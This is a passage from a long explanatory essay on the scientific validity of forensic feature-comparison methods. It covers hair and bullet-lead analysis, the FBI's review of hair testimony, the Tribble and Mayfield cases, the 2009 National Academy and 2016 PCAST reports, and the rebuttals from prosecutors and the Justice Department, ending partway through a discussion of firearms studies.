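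PCAST's formula for the probability of a shared source makes this clearer. If 71 of the 80 matches were right, the odds that a matched hair came from the named person were about eight to one. If half of all the hairs the examiners compared came from that person, the odds were even before the comparison, and a match multiplied them by eight. If four in five of the hairs did, the odds were already four to one, and a match only doubled them. For a defendant who is one of ten equally plausible sources, a match that multiplies the odds by eight leaves a 47 percent chance that the hair is his, and a match that doubles them leaves 18 percent. In a weak case, then, a hair match could easily be wrong more often than right. Nobody had measured the sensitivity or the false positive rate in casework, so a jury could not work out how much a match added.

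Houck and Budowle concluded that their study demonstrated the usefulness of hair microscopy. Other examiners defended it in a submission on NIST's website, correctly noting that nobody knew the true sources of hairs from real cases. But this also means that nobody can confirm the 71 apparent successes. Slides on the National Academies website compared the nine exclusions to blood typing. Two people can both have type A blood, and the typing is not mistaken just because DNA later tells them apart. The comparison is fair to an examiner who correctly described what was under the microscope. But a hair examiner cannot tell the jury how common the matching features are, as a blood-typing expert can for type A.

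### Santae Tribble

In July 1978 someone wearing a stocking mask killed a taxi driver in Southeast Washington, D.C., and police found a stocking with hairs in it near the scene. Santae Tribble was 17 at the time. At his trial, an FBI agent testified that a hair from the stocking matched Tribble's, and the jury heard that the chance of a mistake was one in 10 million. History News Network attributes that number to the prosecutors, while the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, attributes it to the FBI analyst.

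Whoever said it, the number had no basis. Even Gaudette's flawed 1974 study implied a rate of about one in 40,000, some 250 times higher. The jury convicted Tribble, and he served 28 years. A different jury, or different handling of the same evidence, might have led to a different verdict, since his alleged accomplice, a man named Wright, was acquitted of the same murder.

According to *Santae Tribble RIP District of Columbia* (2020), mitochondrial DNA testing had shown that the hair used to convict another prisoner, Gates, was not his. Tribble then contacted Gates's lawyer, Sandra Levick of the Public Defender Service, and she sent the hair evidence from Tribble's case for the same test. Wright also gave a DNA sample. On 5 January 2012 the results excluded both Tribble and Wright.

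Prosecutors agreed to drop the murder charge because the results raised substantial doubts about Tribble's guilt, but Santa Clara Law reports that prosecutors did not support full exoneration. He had to ask a judge for a certificate of innocence. GBH's *What happens after jurors get it wrong* (2012) describes how two of the jurors who had convicted him led the campaign for it. The judge granted the certificate later that year and found "clear and convincing evidence" that he had not committed the crimes, according to NBC4 Washington's *D.C. Man's Murder Conviction Officially Overturned*. Tribble died in June 2020, aged 59, after a long illness that his son attributed to his years in prison.

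### The review of FBI testimony

Tribble's case and others like it led the FBI and the Justice Department to review what hair examiners had told juries before 2000. The Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) took part. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* explains that the government identified nearly 3,000 cases in which FBI examiners had reported on hairs or testified about them. Reviewers had examined about 500 by March 2015. Where the defendant had pleaded guilty, they could read only the laboratory report. In 268 cases, the examiner's trial testimony had helped incriminate the defendant, and reviewers read the transcript.

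They counted three kinds of overstatement, which Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) and Cole and colleagues describe:

- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability or other statistical weight for which there were no data.
- The examiner cited long experience, such as the number of hairs examined and how seldom two people's had looked alike, as proof that the match was right.

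The last of these rests on the same mistake as the FBI's claim of one fingerprint error in 11 million.

FBI hair examiners had overstated the evidence in 257 of the 268 trials, or 96 percent. Of 28 examiners, 26 had given flawed testimony or written flawed reports, according to the joint announcement in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair*. By 2018 the review covered 484 cases, and 93 percent of them contained errors.

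The review assessed how examiners described their matches and did not test whether the matches were correct. An examiner can exaggerate a match or describe it modestly whether or not it is correct. Some newspapers nevertheless took the result to mean that the FBI had matched the wrong hairs nine times in ten. The FBI never published a full account of the review's methods, so outsiders cannot easily check how reviewers classified borderline statements.

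Cole and colleagues found that overstatements were 86 percent more common in examiners' trial testimony than in their written reports. They think the most likely explanation is pressure to convict. At trial, lawyers could also ask how rare the features were, and an honest examiner would have had to say that nobody knew.

Hair comparison contributed to false convictions even when examiners worded their findings carefully. Cole and colleagues found at least 129 people in the National Registry of Exonerations whose false convictions rested partly on hair comparison. They studied 125 of them, who had spent an average of more than 15 years in prison. State or local examiners had handled all but 19 of the cases. By the FBI's own criteria, those examiners had overstated the evidence in only 39 percent of the cases where a hair had pointed to the defendant. In the rest, they had kept to phrases such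 as "similar" or "consistent with".

At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, a Wisconsin analyst testified that a hair from Avery's shirt was consistent with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could say only that a shared source was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, who was innocent of that crime.

This does not prove that the modest phrases misled jurors, because the registry contains only wrongful convictions, most of them involved other evidence too, and the researchers lacked complete transcripts for about 70 percent of the cases. For the same reasons, the gap between 39 percent and 93 percent is not a reliable comparison of local examiners with the FBI. But the cases do show that an innocent defendant can be convicted even when the examiner keeps to approved wording.

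The FBI hired a consultancy, ABS Group, to investigate the causes, and in 2018 the consultancy mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfidence among the laboratory's managers. Others have pointed out that FBI examiners used to be sworn agents and that some had no scientific training. The FBI may also have spread its examiners' habits to state and local examiners, several hundred of whom it had trained. Course notes kept by one of these trainees, Joyce Gilchrist, suggest that the FBI taught them to get round the limits of the method by saying how rarely they had seen two people's hairs match. According to the National Institute of Justice, the body that accredited crime laboratories encouraged its members in 2013 to review their own hair testimony but did not require it. Cole and colleagues knew of no more than 17 states that had started a review, and none had published results.

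### Bullet-lead analysis

Hair examiners compared hairs by eye, while the FBI's chemists used a precise instrument to compare bullets, but the chemists' testimony still went wrong at the same point.

FBI examiners used bullet-lead analysis when police had no gun to test, or when the bullet was too mangled to show marks from the barrel. For example, police might recover a bullet fragment from a victim and find a partly used box of cartridges in the suspect's home. The examiner would measure the concentrations of seven elements, such as arsenic, antimony and copper, in the fragment and in the cartridges' bullets. If none of the concentrations differed measurably, the examiner would testify that the bullets probably came from the same "source". A jury could easily take "source" to mean the box in the suspect's home.

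The FBI asked the National Research Council to assess bullet-lead analysis. The council's review, *Forensic Analysis* (2004), found no fault with the instrument, which was the best available, but criticized the statistics. The FBI's written protocol used "chaining", which compares each bullet with the next and groups those that agree. If bullet A is close to B and B is close to C, all three go into one group, even if A and C are clearly different. A crime-scene bullet can therefore be grouped with the suspect's bullets without resembling most of them.

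FBI staff appeared to have replaced chaining with direct comparison but had not updated the protocol. The FBI claimed that the newer procedure would falsely match only one pair in 2,500. That figure is the rate of measurement error, meaning how often the laboratory would fail to distinguish two bullets of different composition. It is not the chance that a stranger's ammunition would match.

That second chance depends on how many bullets share a composition. The committee found that one uniform volume of lead could yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small .22 calibre bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of 50, so bullets from thousands of different boxes might match. Manufacturers also added scrap lead to the melt at random times and mixed bullets from different melts in storage bins. A single box could therefore hold as many as 14 distinct compositions, and two bullets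 from it might not match.

A match would still mean something if all the matching boxes had gone to distant states, but much less if a local shop had sold them to half the town. The committee tried to find out where manufacturers sent their ammunition, but the data either did not exist or were commercial secrets.

The committee did not recommend abandoning the method. It would have let an examiner testify that a match makes it more likely that two bullets came from the same volume of lead. But it said the data could not support linking a bullet to a particular box, and that experts should not give a probability that the bullet came from the defendant.

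The FBI responded by citing about 50 articles that supported the technique, but it suspended the tests. By April 2005 a New Jersey appeals court had rejected the method and reversed a murder conviction, and *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) reported that hundreds of other cases could follow. The FBI ended the tests for good that September. *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* (Sniffen, 2005) reported that the bureau notified 300 police and other agencies that had received positive results, but said it had not determined that any of those results were wrong. In November 2007, after the *Washington Post* and CBS News raised concerns that this notice was not clear enough, the FBI (2007) announced further outreach about the old cases.

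## The scientific reviewers' view that only tests with known answers establish validity

Two months after the FBI ended its bullet-lead tests, Congress ordered a study of forensic science as a whole. The bullet-lead committee had asked how often a stranger's ammunition would match, and found that nobody knew. Scientists who asked the same about other methods concluded that an examiner's word is not evidence of accuracy until someone has tested examiners on samples whose source the testers know. In their view, the crisis began in the laboratories, because jurors heard untested claims and could not have made up for the missing tests however carefully they deliberated.

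### The 2009 report

Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences, which it had chartered in 1863 to advise the government, to study forensic science. A Senate report explained that there was plenty of analysis of what DNA laboratories needed but almost none of what the rest of the field needed. The senators mostly wanted to know how much more money and how many more trained people the field needed, and how to spread good practice.

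The Academy appointed a committee of forensic practitioners, lawyers and scientists, chaired by Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician at Brown University. The National Research Council published the committee's findings as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). The committee found that laboratories lacked money and staff, but it was more worried about the state of knowledge. Extra staff could clear a backlog sooner, but they could not make a weak method better at telling true matches from false ones.

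The committee's best-known finding was that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than nuclear DNA analysis (the ordinary kind of DNA test) could consistently, and with a high degree of certainty, connect evidence to a specific person or source.

The committee reported a lack of evidence on the other methods, and said that for the most part nobody could tell how serious their limitations were. It had decided early on that evaluating every method in detail was not feasible. Some newspapers made its finding sound broader than it was, but the committee did not find the methods useless. It thought a hair examiner might reliably describe some characteristics of the person a hair came from, without being able to identify that person. It also noted that researchers had done more work on fingerprints than on bite marks.

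The committee also worried about bias, citing 2006 experiments in which Itiel Dror and his colleagues got fingerprint examiners to change their decisions about a print just by presenting it in a different context. Forensic scientists had done so little about the problem that the committee could not estimate its size. It wanted research on whether examiners reach different results when they know a suspect's background or the investigator's theory of the case.

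The Madrid bombing case shows how bias can spread from one examiner to another. In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the bombing matched an American in Portland, Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, but the FBI held the man for two weeks. According to PCAST, the examiner had read ambiguous marks as similarities and explained away the differences. A second examiner knew the first one's conclusion and confirmed it. To an outsider this would have looked like two experts agreeing, although the second opinion added very little.

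Police forces and prosecutors' offices ran many of the laboratories. The committee thought that examiners there might sacrifice proper method to get a quick answer for a particular case. It recommended that Congress pay states and cities to remove every public forensic laboratory from the control of police and prosecutors.

Its main proposal was a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, which would set and enforce standards, fund research, and decide who should accredit laboratories and certify examiners. The committee rejected the existing agencies it considered for this role. The National Science Foundation knew how to fund research but had few ties to crime laboratories. NIST had only a modest forensic programme, and the committee doubted that practitioners would see it as a natural leader. The Justice Department's main job is to enforce the law, whereas forensic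 science has to serve defendants as well as prosecutors. Congress could not order state and local laboratories to change, but the committee expected conditional federal funding to persuade them.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could do. It concluded that courts and laboratories still needed a clear account of what makes a forensic method valid, and that someone needed to check individual methods against it. PCAST gathered more than 2,000 papers and consulted a panel that included nine current or former federal judges.

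Its argument starts from the idea that feature comparison is a kind of measurement. A report that two rods are the same length means little unless the listener knows how precise the ruler was. Doctors accept this about their own tests. A laboratory's average error rate in blood typing may not fit a particular patient, but nobody objects to measuring it for that reason.

PCAST separated two questions that courts had often treated as one. The first, foundational validity, concerns the method. Empirical studies must have shown that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner repeatedly gets the same result with samples from the same sources, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result with the same samples. Accuracy is a separate requirement. The forensic dentists who could not agree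 on which injuries were bites did not meet even the reproducibility requirement.

Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown, in tests scored against known answers, that they can use the method, and then have used it properly. Other scientists can check this only if they can see the laboratory notes. The examiner's claims must also not go beyond what the studies support. If a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, the examiner must not suggest to the jury that the rate is lower.

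The two kinds of validity correspond to two conditions in Rule 702, reliable methods and their reliable application to the facts. A careless examiner can misapply a valid method, but the reviewers did not think that removing a few bad examiners would solve the problem, because careful work does not show that an untested method is valid.

PCAST also warned that lawyers and scientists use the word "error" differently. Lawyers often take it to imply fault, while scientists also count false matches by examiners who followed every step correctly, such as when two strangers' hairs happen to look alike. With DNA from one person, coincidental matches are so rare that sample mix-ups and contamination may cause hundreds of times as many false matches. An expert who tells the jury only the chance of a coincidental match therefore leaves out most of the risk of a false one.

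### What a validation study must do

Scientists can validate DNA analysis of a single person by testing each step. For a subjective method, PCAST accepts only black-box studies as proof of foundational validity. These studies have to meet several conditions:

- The testers must know the true source of every sample, and the samples must resemble those in real cases. An error rate for clean, complete fingerprints is no guide to smudged partial ones.
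- The study must include many examiners and many samples, because a small study leaves the true error rate too uncertain.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. Gaudette's 1974 hair study broke this rule.
- The researchers must settle the design and the analysis in advance, as in a clinical trial of a drug. Otherwise they can change the rules after seeing the results.
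- The people who run or oversee the study must have no stake in how it turns out.
- Other scientists must be able to see the data, the software and the results.
- Separate groups must repeat the work and reach similar conclusions.

The number of tests required rises quickly with the accuracy that examiners want to claim. To be 95 percent confident that a false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 comparisons of samples from different sources with no false matches. None of the bite-mark or hair studies that followed the other rules came close to that number.

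A juror who does not know the subject cannot judge whether the test prints were as poor as the print in the case, but can ask who paid for a study, how many groups repeated it and whether the data are public. The juror still has to defer to whoever reports that the studies were sound, but is then trusting people who have tested examiners and who have less reason than the examiner to want a particular result.

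The history of DNA evidence suggests that such demands are realistic. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York case, the court held a 15-week hearing on whether to admit DNA evidence. The independent experts for both sides came to agree that the evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists then rebuilt the method, and it became the standard against which people now judge other forensic methods.

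PCAST gave part of the credit to molecular biologists who used DNA analysis in medicine and agriculture. They knew the technique well and did not depend on police work for a living. Bite-mark comparison has no comparable group of outside experts, because hardly anyone needs to identify the source of a bite mark except in a criminal case. Outsiders are therefore less likely to come across its mistakes, which increases the need for deliberate tests.

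### Why experience and certification are no substitute

PCAST accepted that experience is enough for some expert testimony, such as a surgeon's opinion on whether another surgeon acted appropriately in an operation. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is a question of fact, and an examiner cannot answer it by exercising judgement.

Experience also rarely corrects examiners' mistakes, because they seldom find out the true answer in a real case. An examiner might make the same mistake for 20 years and grow more confident. Training has a similar weakness, because people can be thoroughly trained in a method that does not work.

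Some fields had written this reliance on experience into their rules. In 2011 the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners issued a "theory of identification" that allows an examiner to declare that one tool made two marks if they are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when the examiner considers it a practical impossibility that another tool made the mark.

PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI laboratory replied by defining practical impossibility as the certainty an examiner has once the marks agree sufficiently, which left "sufficient agreement" and "practical impossibility" defined by each other. PCAST found the same problem in the leading textbook on shoeprints. The book allows an identification from a single mark if an experienced examiner believes the mark would not occur on another shoe. In PCAST's paraphrase, a positive identification "depends on the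 examiner being positive about the identification".

Other researchers had tried to establish validity by proving that the things they compared were unique. For a 2012 paper, a researcher studied 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, which one man had worn over eight years. The runner carefully made prints on paper with black shoe polish, and the researcher found small differences between the pairs. PCAST considered this beside the point, since any two objects differ if one looks closely enough. A court needs to know whether examiners can find those differences in the kind of print a burglar leaves. Features that are not unique can still be useful if someone has measured how often they lead examiners to the wrong source.

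PCAST then observed that pseudosciences also have the usual marks of a respectable profession, including certification, accreditation, journals, written protocols and codes of ethics. Agreement among practitioners does not establish validity either. Forensic dentists had a certifying board, published guidelines and plenty of confidence, but their false positive rate in the better experiments was about one in six.

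These are the indirect cues that judges and jurors can see most easily. PCAST's argument implies that all of them can be present even when a method does not work. They are still of some use once researchers have validated the method, because a well-designed proficiency test can then show that a particular examiner uses it accurately. An examiner who has passed such a test is more likely to be accurate than one who has never taken it.

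### How much a match is worth

An example shows why the reviewers cared so much about the false positive rate. Suppose the other evidence gives a 1 percent chance that a mark came from the defendant, as if he were one of 100 equally plausible people. Suppose also that the method never misses a true match, and that the examiner declares a match.

Suppose an examiner makes 10,000 comparisons of this kind, and the samples share a source in 100 of them. The examiner correctly declares those 100 matches but, with a false positive rate of 17 percent, also declares 1,683 matches among the other 9,900. Only 100 of the 1,783 declared matches are right, so the probability that the defendant's match is right is about 6 percent.

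If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the examiner declares only about ten false matches. About 100 of 110 matches are then right, and the probability is 91 percent. PCAST's formula gives the same answers, with prior odds of 99 to 1 against a shared source:

- At a rate of 17 percent, BF is 1 / 0.17, or about 5.9, and 5.9 / (5.9 + 99) is about 0.06.
- At a rate of 1 in 1,000, BF is 1,000, and 1,000 / (1,000 + 99) is about 0.91.

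PCAST held that a reliable method should have a false positive rate below 5 percent, and perhaps well below. In this example, a rate of exactly 5 percent would give a probability of 17 percent, and reaching 99 percent would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Imperfect sensitivity would also lower the probability, from 91 percent to 83 percent if the method caught only half the true matches.

The jury may hear the same testimony whether the true figure is 6 percent or 91 percent. PCAST concluded that a match has no value as evidence if nobody has measured the method's accuracy. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a 6 percent chance is still about six times the 1 percent that the jury started with, and an untested method may provide information that nobody has measured. But a juror who does not know the method's accuracy cannot tell how much to raise that estimate, and PCAST expected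 jurors to raise it too much.

### The verdicts on seven methods

PCAST evaluated six methods in detail. For hair comparison, it reviewed only the paper in which the Justice Department had defended the method.

| Method | Verdict on foundational validity in 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture from two | Valid | Scientists have measured the reliability of each step |
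| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when examiners interpret it subjectively; valid within limits for some software | Most published tests of the software covered a narrow range of mixtures |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | No suitable black-box studies, and high false positive rates in the studies that exist |
| Fingerprints from crime scenes | Valid | Two well-designed black-box studies, though they showed more errors than many jurors would expect |
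| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | Only one well-designed black-box study |
| Shoeprints, when matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable black-box studies |
| Hair under the microscope | Not shown to be valid | The studies that the Justice Department cited did not establish it |

PCAST's two verdicts on DNA show that it was judging particular uses of a technique. A complex mixture contains DNA from several people in unknown proportions, and an examiner often cannot tell how many people contributed. Many different people's profiles may fit the mixture, so the chance that an innocent person fits can be millions of times higher than with a sample from one person.

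Programmers had written software to replace the examiner's judgement, and PCAST considered it a major improvement. PCAST accepted some programs for mixtures of three people in which each person supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, but the developers had carried out most of the tests. In a New York murder case in 2016, two leading programs gave different answers on whether the defendant's DNA could be in a tiny sample from the victim's fingernail, and the judge excluded the evidence. Replacing an examiner with a program makes results more consistent, but researchers still have to measure how often the program is wrong.

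Fingerprint examiners gained better evidence for their method between the two reports. In 2009 they had few suitable studies to cite, and critics were attacking their old claim to be infallible. The FBI laboratory responded by running a black-box study, and in 2016 PCAST called the method valid. The study did not support the claim of infallibility, but it gave courts an error rate they could use. PCAST's finding also makes it harder to argue that the reviewers had set a standard no human examiner could meet.

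### What became of the recommendations

Among its eight recommendations, PCAST asked NIST to evaluate the main methods and publish a report every year, with $4 million for the evaluations and another $10 million for research. It also asked NIST to lead the development of objective, computer-based methods for comparing fingerprints and bullets. It urged federal prosecutors to stop offering testimony based on untested methods, or at least to admit in court that the methods had not been tested. It wanted judges to forbid phrases such as "100 percent certainty" and "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty".

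The 2009 committee had wanted a single independent agency with power over standards, funding and research, and had doubted that NIST could fill that role. PCAST's plan gave NIST a smaller role, in which it would evaluate methods but not regulate anyone.

In response to the 2009 report, the Justice Department and NIST set up the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013. Its 32 members included scientists, judges, lawyers and practitioners. It could only advise the Attorney General, and the Deputy Attorney General was one of its two chairs. This was weaker than the governance from outside the Justice Department that the 2009 committee had wanted. In 2014 NIST created a separate organisation to develop technical standards. The commission took up some of the reviewers' concerns, and in March 2016 it advised against the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" because it has no scientific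 meaning and may mislead jurors.

The political support did not last. On 6 January, PCAST (2017) approved an addendum responding to comments on its report. Two weeks later, the president it advised left office. In April, Attorney General Jeff Sessions closed the commission. Press extracts in the National Academies' *Media Coverage* include his worry that prosecutors would face challenges on "the most basic issues in a trial" if outsiders examined the validity of courtroom evidence. The reviewers would have answered that prosecutors should be able to defend whether a method works. Keith Harward, who had left prison a year earlier, was in Washington that week for the commission's meeting. In June, scientific organisations renewed their call for an independent body.

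The recommendation for scientific evaluations fared better. Congress began to fund them in 2018, and NIST's *Scientific Foundation Reviews* listed five by September 2023. NIST had published reviews of digital evidence and bite marks, and a draft review of DNA mixtures. It had begun work on firearms and shoeprints but was still describing what those reviews would do. The list did not include fingerprints or hair.

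## The practitioners' and prosecutors' view that trained judgement is reliable

Prosecutors and forensic practitioners began rejecting PCAST's report on the day it came out. Amie Ely's summary of the reaction for the association of state attorneys general listed criticism from the FBI, crime laboratories and local prosecutors. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations. She remained confident that forensic evidence, properly used, "helps juries identify the guilty and clear the innocent".

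These critics held that trained examiners usually judge correctly, and that PCAST had demanded a kind of proof that neither science nor the law requires. When examiners did go wrong, the critics tended to blame careless work or overstated testimony, not the methods. They thought juries could weigh any remaining doubt.

### The prosecutors' letter

In November 2016 the National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama on behalf of 2,500 district attorneys. It first questioned PCAST's independence. PCAST wanted validation studies from people with no stake in the results, but its co-chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which had argued for years that these methods were unproven. The association also complained that the working group included no forensic scientists.

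These are good reasons to check PCAST's work, and its critics could do so because PCAST had published its criteria and the error counts it relied on. They could also have refuted PCAST by producing a suitable study it had missed. In its 2017 addendum, PCAST said it had reviewed more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents, most of which it had already read, and it changed none of its verdicts.

The association based its legal argument on Rule 702's distinction between scientific knowledge and technical or other specialised knowledge. It read *Daubert* as requiring scientific validity only from scientific experts, and *Kumho Tire* as letting other experts rely on the knowledge and experience of their discipline. It accused PCAST of classing feature comparison as measurement science just to bring it under the stricter test. But even on the association's reading, the testimony has to be reliable,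 and a discipline's error rate is the same whether or not it is classed as a science.

Some fingerprint specialists compared their work with medicine, where doctors often rely on experience without firm evidence. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires the doctor's methods to be reliable. It accepted that experience helps an examiner carry out a valid method properly. Many forensic organisations thought they could establish a method's validity without testing examiners on it, but none could name another way.

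The prosecutors correctly complained that PCAST had not applied its own criteria to the two fingerprint studies it accepted. The FBI laboratory had run one study and a police department the other, so neither was independent. PCAST had admitted this weakness in the FBI study. The only firearms study it accepted came from a laboratory with no ties to the police, so on this point the evidence for firearms was better than that for fingerprints.

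### The Justice Department's statement

The Justice Department published a fuller answer in January 2021, a week before a new administration took office. It did so because several courts had relied on PCAST when they limited what firearms examiners could tell juries, according to its press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors on Science*.

In the unsigned statement, the Department of Justice argued that examiners do not measure anything. It took its definition of measurement from the international vocabulary of metrology, which PCAST had itself cited. Under that definition, a measurement produces a quantity, which has a size that a number can express. The colour of a paint sample has no such size, and the Department believed the ridge pattern in a fingerprint has none either. Examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions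 in words.

That is a fair description of what examiners do, but researchers can still test them on samples with known answers and count the mistakes. Carter (2021), in *DOJ's Forensic Science Guidance is Putting the Innocent At-Risk*, replied for the Union of Concerned Scientists that a method needs empirical support whatever branch of science it belongs to. The Department conceded that the classification does not affect whether a court may admit the evidence.

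The Department's more substantial objection was to PCAST's validation criteria. It found none of them novel or controversial individually, but it objected to requiring all of them together, in several black-box studies, before calling a method valid. PCAST had compared its criteria to the rules for drug trials, but the Food and Drug Administration calls its own guidance non-binding and accepts several kinds of evidence, including well-documented case histories. The international standard for testing laboratories also lets each laboratory decide how to validate its methods.

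The Department preferred an approach called convergent validity, which it took from a 2017 review of fingerprint evidence by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Under this approach, studies with different weaknesses can together justify a conclusion that none of them could justify alone. That is reasonable, but if many studies share a flaw that makes examiners look better than they are, their agreement will be misleading.

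The Department also denied that an error rate from a study applies to a particular case, because examiners' skill and the difficulty of comparisons vary. Laboratories also have safeguards that most studies leave out, such as a second examiner who checks the work. The Department argued that a court needs to know whether this laboratory made a mistake in this case, and that a defendant who doubts the result can usually have the evidence examined again.

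All of this is true of any average, but it does not show that the average error rate is too high. In casework, examiners may know things about the suspect that push them towards a match, and examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. PCAST had therefore warned that error rates in casework could be higher than the measured ones. If the average is a poor guide to a particular examiner's accuracy, the laboratory can test that examiner. Without such a test, the average is still the best number available to the jury.

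The statement drew several rebukes. The Innocence Project (2021) said in a letter to the acting attorney general that the Department had rejected PCAST's scientific principles, and Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021) called the statement an "unsigned, unattributed attack". Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), filed for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the Department to retract the statement.

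### Whether the fault lay in the wording

The National District Attorneys Association claimed there was no evidence that the scientific basis of feature comparison had caused wrongful convictions. It said PCAST had confused methods with their misuse, and gave DNA mixtures as an example. In 2015, Texas laboratories changed how they calculated one statistic for mixtures, and their results changed dramatically. PCAST thought the method lacked adequate rules, but the prosecutors argued that laboratories had misapplied a sound method, and cited papers that explained how to use it properly.

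The Justice Department had meanwhile written rules for its examiners' testimony. Examiners may not claim absolute certainty, a zero error rate, or a match "to the exclusion of all other sources". They may still report a "source identification" if they would not expect to find the same combination of features in another source.

The overstatements in FBI hair testimony give this view some support, but different wording would not have corrected the hair matches that DNA testing showed to be wrong. The Department's rules also forbid numerical probabilities without suitable data. That stops an examiner from inventing a number, but the jury then hears "identification" without one.

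Prosecutors want to let jurors weigh the evidence, but jurors need an error rate to do so. The association argued that error rates are a question of fact, for experts to testify about and jurors to resolve. PCAST also wanted jurors to hear them. The Justice Department, however, denied that rates from black-box studies apply to other examiners and cases. Without those rates, jurors would have to guess. In one experiment that PCAST cited, mock jurors estimated the false positive rate for fingerprints at one in 5.5 million.

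### How accurate fingerprint examiners are

Fingerprint comparison is the practitioners' strongest example. Examiners study a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, then compare it with clean prints taken from a known person and decide whether the two agree. In many laboratories, a second examiner reviews a proposed match. Examiners share no fixed rule for how much agreement is enough. Some look for eight or twelve shared features, while others don't use a number.

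Training improves fingerprint comparison. In a 2011 Australian experiment, Tangen and colleagues gave 37 experts and 37 novices pairs of fingerprints, including some from different people that a computer search had picked as unusually similar. The experts did much better than the novices and wrongly matched only three of 444 similar pairs. PCAST did not count this as a validation study because the participants rated each pair on a 12-point scale, which examiners do not use in real cases.

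The FBI published its black-box study the same year. To make the test hard, the researchers searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The 169 examiners made six false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or one in 604. The upper 95 percent confidence limit on that rate was one in 306. They correctly matched 92.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same person. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners re-examined some of the pairs, including four that they had wrongly matched, and made no false matches in 476 conclusive comparisons.

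A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police produced a much higher rate. Examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or one in 24, with an upper limit of one in 18. The researchers had not searched for lookalikes, so this test should have been easier than the FBI's.

The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 mistakes were probably clerical, as when someone writes down the wrong finger. Without these the rate falls to seven in 960, or one in 137. PCAST refused to remove them after the fact, and the Miami-Dade researchers were not sure which errors were clerical. A false match also does a defendant the same harm if its cause was clerical. Both rates are still worth reporting, because better record-keeping can reduce clerical mistakes but would not help an examiner who cannot tell two prints apart.

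The Justice Department believed that a second examiner would catch most mistakes of either kind. It had suggested to PCAST multiplying the two examiners' error rates. By this method, using the FBI's figure of one in 604, the chance of both examiners making the same false match would be about one in 365,000.

Multiplying the error rates is valid only if the two examiners' mistakes are independent, and a misleading pair of prints could fool both. In the FBI study no two examiners made the same false match, which is encouraging. The Department also wrote that second examiners had detected all the false matches in the Miami-Dade study, but the researchers had second examiners' answers for only 15 of the 42. None of those answers confirmed the match. PCAST thought that blind checking would probably lower the error rate, but that nobody had tested it enough to say by how much.

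### Brandon Mayfield

The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombing. The second examiner who confirmed the match knew the first examiner's conclusion, and many laboratories still checked matches that way at the time of PCAST's review. Some sent only proposed matches for checking, so the second examiner knew what answer to expect.

The first examiner had marked seven points on the Madrid print before comparing it with Mayfield's. He then reinterpreted five to fit Mayfield's print. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI's examiners found as many as ten unusually similar points and then "began to 'find' additional features" that were not in the Madrid print.

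Itiel Dror and his colleagues used the case in one of their 2006 experiments. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, but said that the prints were the ones from the Madrid mistake. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample is tiny, but the experiment compared each examiner's judgement with his or her own earlier judgement of the same prints.

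Mayfield's case shows that "100 percent certainty" is a poor guide to accuracy, though one mistake doesn't show how common such mistakes are. The case also led the FBI to make useful changes. It began requiring examiners to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's, and it began using blind checks in the riskiest cases. In 2015 FBI scientists reported that in more than 90 percent of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked after seeing the other print. Most of those identifications may still have been right, since a clean print can draw attention to details that are really there. But features added after an examiner sees the suspect's print are weaker evidence of a match than they look.

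### What the firearms studies measured

A gun leaves marks on the bullet and on the cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the powder. Some marks come from the gun's design, and every gun of that model leaves them. Examiners use these to rule guns out. They rely on finer scratches to single out one gun, and these come from the cutting tools that made the gun and from wear.

Firearms examiners believed they already had plenty of evidence that their judgement was reliable. In 2009 the head of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error". According to the National District Attorneys Association, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners gave PCAST a list of more than 40 peer-reviewed studies involving nearly a thousand examiners. PCAST discussed nine firearms studies and accepted one.

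Its main objection was to closed-set studies, in which examiners match bullets or cartridge cases to a group of guns and the right gun is always in the group. An examiner can then succeed by picking the closest fit, as in the 2001 bite-mark workshop. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared a related weakness to a Sudoku puzzle, because each answer helps with the next.

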